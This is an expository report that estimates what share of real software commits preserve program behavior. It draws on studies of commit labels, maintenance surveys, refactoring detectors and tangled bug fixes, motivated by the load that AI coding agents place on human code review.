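# How Much Real Software Change Preserves Behavior, and Why It Matters for Oversight

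## What it means for a change to preserve behavior

A change preserves behavior when the program does the same thing after the change as it did before. Programmers aim to preserve behavior when they rewrite code to make it easier to follow or extend. The other broad reason they change software is to make it do something different, such as accept a new kind of payment or stop crashing on an empty file.

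Whether a change should preserve behavior affects how it can be checked. If it should, the old program defines what the new one must do, and a machine can in principle compare the two. When a change is meant to alter behavior, somebody has to decide whether the new behavior is right, because the old program doesn't show what the altered part should do.

This has become pressing because coding agents, AI systems that plan, edit, run and submit code with little human guidance, now write code faster than people can read it. Code review, in which a second person reads each change before it goes in, used to keep pace. The engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that it happened to do so because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding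 tools and found that with agents, reviews take longer, more changes need revision and reviewers leave more comments. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper on more than 100,000 developers, estimates that autonomous agents increase recorded changes by 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. In a survey that Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 45% of engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so its numbers deserve some caution, but they are consistent with Chen and Stratton's findings.

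AI can do some of the reviewing. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that a model reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code. It also warns that people have started to rely on the model's approval, and that the same model both writes and reviews code. So it would help to know how many changes need a person's fresh judgment, and how many need only a reliable check that the code's behavior stayed the same.

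### Commits, diffs, tests and specifications

A program's source code is text, usually spread over many files. Programmers keep its history in a version control system, where each entry, called a commit, records one set of edits. People usually read a commit as a diff, which lists the lines removed and added. On a shared project, a programmer contributes by opening a pull request, a proposed set of commits that others review before it becomes part of the project.

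*SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for telling behavior-preserving commits from others. One small commit in the paper changes a networking program that printed the characters "< " to mark a message as incoming. The new code stores those characters under the name DIRECTION_MARKER_RECEIVE and prints the stored value. Somebody still has to look at the diff, but the program prints the same characters as before.

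Refactoring means restructuring code with the aim of leaving its observable behavior unchanged. Refactorings sometimes change behavior by mistake, but they still count as refactorings because the definition requires the aim, not success. A pure refactoring has no other kind of edit mixed into it.

To find out whether a program works, programmers write tests. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A thousand passing tests cover a thousand situations and leave the others open. A specification, by contrast, is a statement of what the program must do in every situation within its scope. Specifications of whole programs are hard to write. An equivalence specification is much easier, because it says only that the new program must behave like the old one, in some stated sense of "like". The old program supplies the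 right answer for every input. (It supplies its bugs as right answers too.)

### The same for whom?

*On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and colleagues, 2021) traces the usual definition of behavior preservation to the computer scientist William Opdyke. Under this definition, a program must produce the same outputs for the same inputs before and after a change. The definition depends on what counts as an output. Text on the screen surely does, but it is less clear whether running time, memory use, or the exact wording of an error message should count.

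The way out is to name an observer. Let O be the observer and D the set of inputs that matter. Write O(P, x) for everything O can detect when program P runs on input x. Then a change from P to P′ preserves behavior, for O on D, when

O(P, x) = O(P′, x) for every x in D.

Both O and D are choices, and whether a change preserves behavior can depend on either. An observer who detects more will count fewer changes as preserving behavior. Suppose a programmer replaces a slow way of sorting a list with a fast one that gives the same order. The user and any calling program (another program that uses this one) receive the same list, but an observer who measures running time detects the speedup the programmer intended.

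Differences in running time usually don't matter, but in cryptography they can let an attacker work out a password by measuring how long a program takes on various inputs. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* gives this example and adds that most programming languages have no way to specify constant running time. A tool that translates or optimizes such code can therefore make it insecure without changing any of its results.

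The same security firm's article also shows why the set of inputs matters. Its author asked three leading AI models to translate a one-line C function that adds one to a whole number into Python, and all three produced the obvious translation. But whole numbers of this type in C have a maximum value, and C does not define what happens when a program exceeds it. Python's whole numbers have no such limit. The two versions agree below C's maximum, but at the maximum the right translation depends on what the original programmer expected to happen, which the code does not record.

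Researchers on refactoring have mostly settled on an observer somewhere between the person at the screen and the person with the stopwatch. Soares, Gheyi and colleagues, in *Making Program Refactoring Safer*, presented a tool, SafeRefactor, that generates tests to catch changes of behavior after a refactoring. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, used a matching standard when they asked whether AI models can spot faulty refactorings. Their observer is a client, meaning outside code that uses the program only through its public parts. Behavior counts as preserved if the new version still compiles (the computer can still turn its text into a working program) and if the same client code, run unchanged against both versions, meets the same

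- return values, the results that the program hands back,
- printed output,
- exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program,
- externally visible changes to stored data.

Speed and memory are not on the list.

One of their examples shows how a routine edit can fail this standard. A fragment of Java code checked a condition and, only if it held, fetched the first item from an array (a numbered row of stored values). The condition was false and the array was empty, so the program skipped the fetch and printed "ok". A programmer then used an automatic feature of the editor IntelliJ IDEA to move the fragment into a new method (a named piece of code that other code can call). The feature passed the array's first item to the method as an input. Java works out a method's inputs before it runs the method, so the program now tried to fetch the first item of an empty array and crashed. According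 to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers could not understand the problem from the first bug report.

### Two hard cases

Many disputed changes have less visible effects than the crash in that example. Ayub and colleagues open their paper with getTokenList(), a Java method from an Apache open-source project. It returns the pieces, or tokens, into which the program has split a text. The old version copied the tokens into a new list and returned that list. Someone shortened this to a single line, which returns a view of the program's internal array. The view looks like a list and contains the same tokens, but its size is fixed and it shares its contents with the array.

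Suppose the text is "red green blue". A caller that only prints the tokens gets the same three words from both versions. Appending "yellow" to the list works with the old version but throws an exception with the new one. The worst case is a caller that replaces "red" with "pink" in its list. In the old version, this changed only the caller's private copy, but in the new version it changes the program's internal array, so the next caller to request the tokens receives "pink green blue" without any error.

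So whether the change preserves behavior depends on the observer. It does for a user whose application only displays tokens. It does not for calling programs in general, and under the client standard, one caller that behaves differently is enough to say that the change does not preserve behavior. Someone measuring memory would also notice a difference, probably a welcome one, because the new version no longer copies the tokens. To a reviewer reading the diff, the change looks like a good refactoring, because it replaces several clumsy lines with one neat line.

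The other case is harder because the definitions disagree about whether the behavior has changed. A commit changes one word in the declaration of a Java method, from private to public, and leaves the method's contents alone. Any code can now call the method, whereas before only code in the same class (a bundle of methods and data) could.

Three members of the SemaDiff team met this question while labeling 183 commits by hand. They had to debate 41 ambiguous ones, and 15 of those added some functionality without touching the program's existing logic. The team decided to count every such addition as a change of behavior, on the ground that newly opened access might allow misuse, above all in a library, which exists for other programs to call. Gheyi and colleagues told their AI models to compare only methods that are public in both versions. On that rule the newly public method drops out of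 the comparison and the commit normally passes. (Normally, because Java has a trap here. If a more specialized class happens to contain a method of the same name, making the original public can cause Java to run the other method in its place.)

Both rules are reasonable. The client rule protects people who already use the program, and the SemaDiff rule also covers what future users might do with it. A security reviewer has good reason to prefer the stricter rule, because a method that deletes files without confirmation may stop being harmless once less careful code can reach it. The choice of rule also affects the statistics. If SemaDiff had counted those 15 commits as behavior-preserving, the behavior-preserving share of its collection would have been about eight percentage points higher.

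### Hyrum's law

Such choices are hard to avoid, because taking the strictest observer available, and so requiring that nobody anywhere can detect a difference, would rule out almost every change to widely used software. *Software Engineering at Google* calls the reason Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its makers promised.

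The Google engineers' example is a hash-based set, a common way of storing a collection of items. If a program stores five fruits in the set, it gets them back in a seemingly arbitrary order. Experts will say that no program should rely on that order, and a maintainer may have good reasons to change it, such as speed or defense against a known attack. But programs come to rely on it anyway, often without the programmers noticing. Some languages shuffle the order on purpose to prevent this, but the engineers report that some code uses the shuffling as a source of random numbers, so removing it would break that code.

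Clear promises about an interface give its owner some room to make changes, but the Google engineers say such promises can only reduce the problem. So for an equivalence specification, somebody has to decide which observable differences do not count. That decision is about what users should be able to rely on, and a machine that compares two versions cannot infer it from the code. However, people can make the decision once for a whole kind of change instead of once per commit.

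### What developers mean by "refactoring"

A commit that its developer labels "refactor" may not preserve behavior, because many developers don't define the word that way. *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* (Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2012) surveyed 1,290 Microsoft engineers who had used the word to describe their own recent changes, and 328 replied. Of their definitions, 46% did not mention preserving behavior, semantics or functionality, while 78% described refactoring as improving some aspect of the program, such as readability, maintainability or performance. One engineer wrote, "Rewriting code to make it better in some way." Another said that behavior should strictly stay the same, but that refactoring usually happens while people add features or fix bugs.

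The 46% who left behavior preservation out of their short written answers did not necessarily reject it, and some may have thought it too obvious to mention. The survey is also old and covers one company. Still, its respondents used the word "refactoring" at work, and 77% of them saw a risk that refactoring would introduce subtle bugs or break things that used to work. Calling a change a refactoring is decent evidence of what the developer was trying to do, but much weaker evidence of what the program did afterwards. One respondent to Kim and colleagues asked for "a better validation tool that checks correctness of refactoring" rather than a better refactoring tool.

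### Two shares to estimate

How much reading such a tool could save depends on the share of real changes that preserve behavior for a stated observer, and on the share that a machine can confirm do so. If the checker never wrongly approves a change, the second share can at most equal the first. In practice it will be smaller, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 changes in 100 preserve behavior for calling programs and that a machine can confirm this for 15. People must still review the other 85, although 25 of those require no decision about what the program should do. Choosing an observer that detects fewer differences in behavior tends to raise both shares, but the machine's approval then guarantees less.

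## Counting changes by their stated purpose

The easiest way to estimate how many changes preserve behavior is to use the purposes programmers give for their changes. Researchers began doing this in the 1970s with software maintenance, the work done on a program after it goes into use. In 1976 E. Burton Swanson divided that work into three categories, and the US National Bureau of Standards' *Guidance on Software Maintenance* still used them in 1983. Corrective work repairs errors. Adaptive work adjusts a program to changes around it, such as a new computer or a new law. Perfective work improves the program in other ways, for example by making it faster or easier to maintain.

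### The 1978 survey

In 1978 Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins published a survey of 69 maintenance managers, who estimated how their organizations divided maintenance time. The estimates came to 17.4% corrective, 18.2% adaptive, 60.3% perfective and 4.1% other. Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003) point out in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* that the three top-selling software engineering textbooks still quoted these figures more than twenty years later.

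The 60.3% that Lientz and colleagues counted as perfective includes user enhancements as well as better documentation and recoding for efficiency. An enhancement makes the program do something new, whereas recoding for efficiency should give the same results sooner, so the figure is not the share of work that left behavior alone.

Lientz and Swanson's larger follow-up survey of 487 organizations gives some idea of what perfective work consists of. According to DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*, which takes its figures from their 1980 book, customer enhancements took 41.8% of maintenance effort, documentation 5.5% and optimization 4.0%. So about four fifths of the perfective work went into new behavior. The breakdown has no item for restructuring code to make it clearer, so managers who did any must have counted it under "other" (3.4%) or in another category.

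Adaptive work also includes both changes that preserve behavior and changes that alter it. A company that moves its payroll program to a new computer wants the same payslips as before, but one that updates it for a new tax law wants different ones. Later definitions didn't separate the two kinds of change either. The National Bureau of Standards put both restructuring and new capabilities under "perfective", while noting that Swanson had not addressed new capabilities. According to Bernstein's summary in *The Maintenance of Software Products*, the international standard for software maintenance also uses the word for both new features and better performance.

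### Measuring the changes themselves

Schach and colleagues examined the change histories of three programs, expecting to confirm the survey. One was a commercial real-time product of about 12,000 lines of code, which had to respond within set time limits. The others were GCC, a collection of compilers, and the core of the Linux operating system. They classified the changes to each module, a separate file of code, by purpose, and split a module's count evenly when its changes had more than one. For Linux and GCC, they also classified each entry in the change log, a list of individual modifications.

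Corrective work made up 53.4% of changes by module and 56.7% by change-log entry. Both figures are more than three times the 17.4% that managers reported. Perfective work made up 36.4% by module and 39.0% by change-log entry.

Schach and colleagues consider several explanations for the gap. One is that the managers had answered for data-processing software, which may need different maintenance from operating systems and compilers. The researchers reply that one of their own programs was a commercial product, but it was a real-time product rather than data-processing software, so this explanation is more plausible than they suggest. They respond more convincingly to the suggestion that object-oriented programming, a newer style of organizing code, had changed maintenance, because none of the three programs used it.

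Another difference is that the managers estimated effort, while Schach and colleagues counted changes. Earlier research had found that a repair takes about 1.8 times as much effort as a perfective change of similar size, so they argue that converting their counts into effort would widen the gap. That follows if repairs and enhancements are about the same size. If the typical repair is five lines and the typical enhancement is five hundred, repairs can be most of the changes but a small part of the work. Schach and colleagues admit that, in their log counts, correcting one comment line and rewriting a whole faulty module each count as one corrective change.

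Schach and colleagues put most of the blame on the managers' answers. When asked what their estimates were based on, 49.3% of the managers said reasonably accurate data, 37.7% said minimal data and 8.7% said no data. The researchers doubt that any of them had accurate data, because their own analysis took three weeks for 138 versions of the real-time product's files and more than nine months for 6,506 versions of Linux modules. They add that some managers may have deliberately understated the repair work, since a lot of it suggests that the software was badly made.

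The managers probably did guess, but the two results don't have to agree, because one is about hours and the other about changes. The count of changes is more useful for review. If more than half of the changes to a program repair errors, then fewer than half can preserve its behavior, not counting the few repairs that only correct comments. We can't tell from Schach and colleagues' categories how much of the perfective remainder preserved behavior.

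### Purpose labels

Many programmers now state the purpose of each commit themselves. Under the Conventional Commits Specification, the commit message starts with a label and a colon, as in "fix: prevent racing of requests". Raj, Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *ComBeautify*, examined 20.76 million commits from 6,500 popular open-source projects and found that about a quarter of the commits used this format. The share rose from 16.3% in 2017 to 35.9% in 2025.

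Ten labels are standard. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *A First Look at Conventional Commits Classification*, wrote a definition for each. Five describe a purpose:

- feat adds a feature,
- fix repairs a bug,
- refactor restructures code without changing its behavior,
- perf makes the program faster or reduces its use of memory,
- style improves readability, for example through indentation or variable names.

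Four others describe what the programmer edited: docs (documentation and comments), test (the tests), build (the instructions for assembling the program, including the outside libraries it uses) and ci (the scripts that test each new version automatically). The label chore covers whatever is left. These labels separate refactoring from new features, which Swanson's categories did not. (Zeng and colleagues match feat to "adaptive", although Lientz and colleagues had counted enhancements as perfective.)

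Programmers don't all use these definitions. The specification defines only feat and fix. For the rest, it refers programmers to the web framework Angular, which defines refactor as "a code change that neither fixes a bug nor adds a feature". A commit that deliberately removes an old feature would fit that description. Zeng and colleagues' definition is stricter, but even some of their examples, such as refining exception handling and removing outdated code, may well affect a calling program.

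Choosing a label also confuses developers. Zeng and colleagues found 52 online questions and complaints about labeling, 30 of them from developers who didn't know which label to use. In one commit to the database InfluxDB, somebody deleted unnecessary lines from a test and labeled the change feat. Raj and colleagues searched for commits that update outside libraries, a routine and well-defined task. Among five common labels, developers chose chore for 46,850 of these commits, fix for 17,462, build for 5,072, feat for 731 and refactor for 131. A commit with two purposes still gets only one label, so the other purpose isn't recorded (*Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*, 2026).

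### How well classifiers assign labels

Most commits carry no label, so researchers build classifiers, programs that assign one. Early classifiers searched commit messages for keywords and usually sorted commits into Swanson's categories. *On the Documentation of Refactoring Types* (AlOmar, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists such attempts from 2006 onward, with accuracies between 52% and 89%. It also describes a study in which Murphy-Hill and colleagues concluded that commit messages are unreliable signs of refactoring, because developers don't consistently mention it.

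More recent classifiers are language models that read the diff as well as the message. Zeng and colleagues labeled 2,000 commits by hand, 200 for each label, leaving out commits with more than one purpose. The two labelers disagreed on only 79 commits, so people can apply the definitions consistently. The researchers then removed the developers' own labels from the messages and trained CodeLlama, a model from Meta, on most of the commits. On the commits held back for testing, CodeLlama chose the right label 76.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4 without special training.

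The classifier did much worse on refactor, the label that matters most here, than on test. Its F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses refactorings or wrongly reports them, was 60.6% for refactor and 90.9% for test. Only chore had a lower score, at 54.0%.

Accuracy also drops on new data. *CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Zeng and colleagues' classifier on 1,160 other commits, again spread evenly over the ten labels, and the classifier got 47.3% right. The best of six general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1, reached 63.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. The classifiers often mislabeled perf, style and fix commits as refactorings. Confusing perf or style with refactor does little harm, because all three should leave the program's results unchanged, but mislabeling a fix as a refactoring counts an intended behavior change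 as one that supposedly preserves behavior.

*Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering* (Al Hasan, Quadir and Tawhid, 2026) tested whether three small open models could assign one of six labels to each of 3,200 InfluxDB commits from the diff alone, without the commit message. Mistral-7B had the highest accuracy, 61.5%, but its precision, roughly how often a label was right when the model used it, was only 38%. This suggests that it gave nearly every commit the same common label. DeepSeek-R1-32B had more even scores, with an accuracy of 57.5%.

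Better models can help only to a limited extent, because the labels mean different things in different projects. When Raj and colleagues trained a separate model for each of twenty projects, using that project's history, the models reproduced the developers' labels between 62% and 95% of the time. When they trained the same model on commits from many projects, the range was 12% to 80%. A high score means that the model labels commits the way a project's developers do, even when the developers are wrong.

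### How common each label is

In the most recent large count, from the same 2026 dataset, 13.4% of about 5.1 million labeled commits were marked "fix", 10.3% "chore", 8.3% "feat", 4.2% "docs" and 2.7% "refactor". The ten most frequent labels cover only 46% of these commits, because developers have invented more than 215,000 labels of their own.

Raj and colleagues don't report removing commits by bots, which automatically update libraries and do similar chores, so their count includes some bot commits. Zeng and colleagues removed bot commits and those with non-English messages, which cut their collection from 276,052 labeled commits to 88,704. The most common labels among the remaining commits were again fix, chore and feat, in that order, but refactor moved ahead of docs. AI agents also use the labels. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports them on 65% of 790 sampled commits that Anthropic's coding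 agent, Claude Code, helped write.

Projects also differ widely in how often they label commits as refactoring. In Raj and colleagues' samples, commits labeled "refactor" made up 0.9% of the total in Gatsby, a tool for building websites, while those with the equivalent label, "ref", made up 24.9% at Sentry, an error-tracking service. We can't tell from the labels alone whether Sentry's developers restructure more or are just more willing to call something a refactoring.

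### Bug reports that did not describe bugs

Of the common labels, "fix" seems the least open to interpretation. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) tested a closely related assumption in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*. They spent 725 hours examining 7,401 issue reports, the entries in which users and developers record problems and requests, from five open-source Java projects. All the reports were marked as resolved. For each one, the researchers worked out what the developers had actually done by reading the discussion and, where that left doubt, the code.

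Herzig and colleagues found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs did not lead to a bug fix. For example, someone complained that the web server Tomcat ignored a setting, and the developers corrected the setting's spelling in the documentation. They suspect this happens mainly because users choose the category when they file a report and tend to call any problem a bug. Many tracking systems also offer "bug" as the default, and developers have little reason to correct the category once they have dealt with the problem.

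Not all of these errors matter for counting behavior changes. Of the reports filed as bugs, 3.9% led to new features, which also change behavior. Another 5.1% led to documentation changes and 2.8% to refactorings, so at least 7.9% probably left behavior alone. The other misfiled reports led to improvements (9.0%) and miscellaneous work (13.0%), and both categories include some changes that preserve behavior and some that don't. So between 8% and 30% of the "bugs" may have ended in a change that preserved behavior. The person who files a report usually chooses its category, and a developer who labels a finished commit "fix" knows more about the change. Still, Herzig and colleagues found that, on average, 29% of the bug reports they could link to particular code changes were misfiled.

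### From labels to behavior

The table below shows whether a calling program should be able to detect each type of change, assuming the label is accurate. Differences in speed and memory use don't count as detectable. The shares come from Raj and colleagues, with "doc" counted under "docs" and "tests" under "test".

By these verdicts, roughly 47% of commits with the common standard labels change behavior, 25% preserve it and 28% could do either. Most of the 25% are changes to documentation, tests and test scripts, which leave the program's own code alone apart from its comments. A machine can often confirm this without comparing behavior. Commits labeled refactor, where an equivalence check would save real reading, make up about 6%. That figure omits behavior-preserving changes labeled chore or build, those with one of the many invented labels, and those among the three quarters of commits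 with no label.

| Label | Share of labeled commits | Behavior for calling programs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| fix | 13.4% | Changes | The old behavior was wrong, and matching it would bring the bug back. |
| feat | 8.3% | Changes | The commit adds behavior. Existing callers may notice nothing, but somebody has to judge the new part. |
| refactor | 2.7% | Preserves | Preservation is the aim, though the developer may miss it or use the word loosely. |
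| perf | 0.8% or less | Preserves | The results should stay the same and only speed or memory use should differ. |
| style | 0.8% or less | Preserves | Layout and names don't affect results, unless the commit renames something that callers use. |
| docs | 5.3% | Preserves | The computer doesn't run documentation or comments. |
| test | 2.5% | Preserves | Callers don't use the tests, although weaker tests may let later mistakes through. |
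| ci | 1.3% | Preserves | The scripts check the program and leave its code alone, though a script that also builds releases could alter them. |
| build | 2.6% | Cannot tell | A new version of an outside library may behave differently. |
| chore | 10.3% | Cannot tell | The label covers anything left over, including many library updates. |

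## Finding refactorings inside mixed commits

Researchers can avoid the problems with labels by looking for refactorings in the code itself, using programs called refactoring detectors. A detector compares two versions of a program and lists the refactorings that appear to have been made between them. The usual choice for Java is RefactoringMiner, by Nikolaos Tsantalis and colleagues.

Detectors find far more refactoring than developers label. In one collection of 21 Java projects, 41% of commits contained at least one refactoring, whereas developers put the label "refactor" on fewer than 3% of labeled commits. Part of the gap comes from tangled commits, which mix edits made for different purposes. A programmer who fixes a bug and also renames a variable will probably label the commit "fix". The detector picks up the renaming, but the bug fix still changes the program's behavior.

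### How RefactoringMiner works

Suppose a shop's program has a method called checkout that adds up the prices in a basket, calculates the tax, adds the tax to the total and prints a receipt. Each step is one statement, or instruction. A programmer moves the two tax statements into a new method called addTax and makes checkout call it. Programmers call this refactoring Extract Method.

RefactoringMiner first turns each version into a syntax tree, a structure in which classes contain methods, methods contain statements, and statements contain names, numbers and operations. It then pairs up the parts of the two trees from the top down, as Chen and Hayashi (2026) describe in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection*. *RefDiff* (2017), which presents a rival detector, gives the order that an early version of RefactoringMiner followed:

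1. Pair the classes, and then the methods and stored values inside them, that have the same name and the same signature (a method's signature lists the inputs it takes).
2. Among the leftovers, pair methods and stored values that have only the name in common. This reveals changed signatures.
3. Pair leftover classes that have similar contents. This reveals classes that someone renamed or moved.

In the shop example, checkout has the same name and signature in both versions, so the two copies form a pair. The new method, addTax, has no counterpart in the old version.

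Next, RefactoringMiner matches statements that are identical, or would be if a small piece, such as a variable name, were swapped. The adding-up and printing statements in the old checkout match those in the new one. The two tax statements in the old checkout have no match in the new one, but they match the two statements in addTax.

In the last step, RefactoringMiner names the change using a rule for each type of refactoring. The rule for Extract Method is roughly that a new method has appeared, an existing method now calls it, and its statements match ones that used to be in the existing method. addTax meets all three conditions, so RefactoringMiner reports an Extract Method and its location.

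The early version recognized 14 types of refactoring, and a recent one recognizes 102. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the tool's precision as 99% and its recall as 94%, so nearly every refactoring the tool reports took place, and it misses about 6% of those it should find.

### What a match does not establish

These accuracy figures measure only whether the named operation took place. Suppose the programmer who created addTax also changed the tax rate from 20% to 25%. The statements would still match despite the different number, and the rule for Extract Method would still apply. RefactoringMiner would correctly report an Extract Method, even though the shop's customers would now pay more.

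Chen and Hayashi found a case in RoboBinding, an open-source Java project. A programmer took two expressions out of a longer line and gave each its own variable, but also wrapped one in an extra method call. RefactoringMiner reported two Extract Variable refactorings, although the second included the extra call, which was not part of the refactoring.

RefactoringMiner's list includes operations that don't preserve behavior on their own. Someya, Chen and colleagues (2025) left out Add Parameter and Remove Parameter in *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* because they needed only operations that preserve behavior. If a method requires another input, existing calls to it stop working.

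A commit that only refactors can also change behavior by mistake, as happened with the shortened getTokenList() method. Ayub and colleagues labeled 183 commits by hand. RefactoringMiner had found at least one refactoring in each, and the team had already removed commits whose messages mentioned bug fixes. They still judged that 95 of the 183 (52%) changed behavior. The team wanted tangled commits as hard cases for its own tool, so we can't use this percentage to estimate how common such commits are in general. But the result shows that a detected refactoring is weak evidence that the whole commit preserves behavior.

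Stricter filtering helps but still misses some mixed commits. *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026) studies how pure refactorings affect a program's energy use. Its automatic filter kept commits that compiled before and after the change, left the tests unchanged and modified code that the tests ran. A manual review of the remaining 543 commits found that 62, about one in nine, were not pure refactorings.

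### Counting commits or counting lines

The 41% figure comes from Niu, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing*. They wanted to stop bug-prediction software from blaming refactorings for bugs, so they built a tool called Code Change Tactics, which runs RefactoringMiner on a commit and then sorts the added lines into categories. In 27,319 commits from 21 Java projects, it found refactoring in 11,288 commits, or 41.3%. Refactoring affected only 10.8% of the added lines, however. (Niu and colleagues sometimes call these "modified lines", but their count leaves out deleted lines, as well as 327 commits with more than 1,000 changed lines.)

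| Kind of added line | Share of added lines | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| New | 78.1% | A line with no counterpart in the old version |
| Edited | 11.1% | An existing line with a change other than refactoring |
| Refactored or moved | 8.7% | A line that changed only through refactoring, or only changed place |
| Propagated | 0.7% | A line that changed because of a refactoring elsewhere, such as a call to a method that now has a new name |
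| Mixed | 1.4% | A line with both a refactoring and another edit |

In their introduction, Niu and colleagues give much larger figures for the last two rows, 8.3% for propagated lines and 15.8% for mixed ones. There they divide the line counts (10,245 and 19,454) by the number of refactored or moved lines (122,774) instead of by all added lines.

Lines that mix a refactoring with another change are rare but easy to misread. In Apache Ivy, a tool that manages external libraries, a programmer renamed the variable "iter" to "iterator" and changed its value on the same line. The new value caused a bug that developers found later. A reviewer who trusted the report of a renaming could have skipped the line.

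By Niu and colleagues' count, refactoring alone explains about 9% of added lines (the refactored, moved and propagated ones), although 41% of commits contain some refactoring. The line figure is better for estimating how much reading a reliable check could save, because a commit with one renamed variable and 500 lines of new features still counts toward the 41%. The 9% is probably somewhat low, because Code Change Tactics labels a line as refactored only when the match is close, so it misses some refactorings, such as splitting one line into two.

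The share of commits also depends on what researchers count as refactoring. Kim, Cai and Kim (2011), in *An Empirical Investigation into the Role of API-Level Refactorings during Software Evolution*, looked only for renamings, moves and changed signatures of methods and larger units. They found such changes in 1,548 of 26,523 commits from three projects, about 6%. *Behind the Scenes* (2021), a study of refactoring and developers' experience, used RefactoringMiner on 748,001 commits and found refactoring in 111,884, or 15%.

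These studies cover different projects, so the definitions may not account for the whole rise from 6% to 41%. But newer versions of RefactoringMiner do count some very small edits. Niu and colleagues describe a commit to the Apache library Commons VFS that only added modifiers, which are keywords that restrict how a program can use a variable or other element. The commit replaced 20 lines in nine files and counts as 23 refactorings.

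Ayub and colleagues quote an even higher figure, that about 74% of commits involve refactoring. They cite a 2022 paper by Nagy and Abdalkareem, *On the Co-occurrence of Refactoring of Test and Source Code*, which, as its title suggests, is about how often programmers refactor tests and source code together. The 74% may well be a share of the commits that contain refactoring, not of all commits. Until the denominator is confirmed, the figure is not good evidence of how common refactoring is.

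The boundaries between commits also affect how many refactorings a tool detects. Chen and Hayashi merged neighboring commits in 32 Java projects and ran RefactoringMiner again. For every 100 refactorings in the original commits, merging revealed about 6 new ones and made about 10 disappear. In the project mbassador, for example, a developer copied a class into a new file in one commit and deleted the original in the next, so the move is visible only when the commits are merged. In RoboBinding, a programmer took two expressions out of a longer line in one commit and put them back in the next, so merging the commits hides the change. Someone who reviews a pull request as a single diff would therefore see different refactorings from someone who reads its commits one by one.

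### Floss refactoring

Refactorings are often mixed with other edits because many programmers tidy code while they add features or fix bugs. Murphy-Hill and colleagues called this floss refactoring, in contrast to root-canal refactoring, in which a programmer sets other work aside to repair the code's structure. *A Survey of Refactoring Detection Techniques Based on Change History Analysis* (Choi, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2018) reports that Murphy-Hill and colleagues found floss refactoring to be frequent. Someone who tidies a method while fixing a bug has little reason to mention it, which helps explain why commit messages are a poor record of refactoring.

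Kim, Cai and Kim found that 29.1% to 44.4% of commits with refactorings also contained a bug fix, depending on the project, compared with about 19% of all commits. These figures probably understate how often commits mix refactorings with other changes. They did not count new features, and they identified fixes mainly from commit messages, a method that found only 76% of the fixes in a sample they checked by hand.

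They also found that mixing is risky. In the core Java tools of Eclipse, a program for writing software, bug fixes made up 26.1% of the five commits before a refactoring and 30.3% of the five after it. In a sample of these cases, the researchers often found mistakes made while combining a refactoring with an intended behavior change. Refactoring could also have raised the number of fixes by exposing old bugs.

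Floss refactoring is a problem for equivalence checking. If a commit renames forty variables and fixes one bug, the old and new programs behave differently, so a check of the whole commit should fail. Reviewers can use the check to skip the renamings only if a person or tool first separates them from the fix. Review tools that hide refactorings from the reader depend on the same separation.

### Bug fixes, line by line

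Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, studied 3,498 commits that fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Four people independently labeled each of the 289,904 changed lines as part of the fix, a test, documentation, a refactoring, a spacing change or an unrelated improvement. A label counted if at least three of the four agreed. To get this much labeling done, the researchers offered co-authorship to anyone who labeled at least 200 commits carefully and helped review the paper.

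In the median commit, 25% of the changed lines contributed to the fix. Herbold and colleagues estimate that the true figure is between 22% and 38%. The lower bound is the bottom of the confidence interval for the median. The upper bound is the top of that interval, 29.2%, plus the 8.9% of lines that might have been part of the fix but on which the labelers couldn't agree. The abstract gives a different range, 17% to 32%.

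Much of the rest is tests and documentation, which are good to include with a bug fix. Tests made up 39.6% of all changed lines and documentation 14.0%. In production code alone, the code that runs when people use the program, 75% of the changed lines in the median commit served the fix.

The paper gives three different ranges around this 75%: 60% to 93% in the text, 69% to 93% in the summary that follows, and 66% to 87% in the abstract. For production code, the confidence interval is 70.6% to 79.2% and labelers disagreed on 14.3% of the lines, so the calculation behind the 22% to 38% range gives about 71% to 93%. The summary's range is closest to this, and the 60% in the text looks like a mistake.

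The result again depends on whether one counts lines or commits. Only 49.2% of all changed lines of production code served a fix, because some large commits contained many other changes. Documentation made up 21.7% of the lines and spacing 7.4%, and a tool can recognize most of both without comparing behavior. Refactorings made up only 3.7%, and only 7.8% of the commits had any in their production code. By this count, few bug-fixing commits contain refactorings, even though commits with refactorings often contain bug fixes. Separating out the refactorings would save a reviewer of these commits much less reading than separating out the comments and blank lines.

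The 3.7% may be too low, because the labelers most often disagreed about whether a line belonged to the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement, and lines they couldn't agree on don't count as refactorings.

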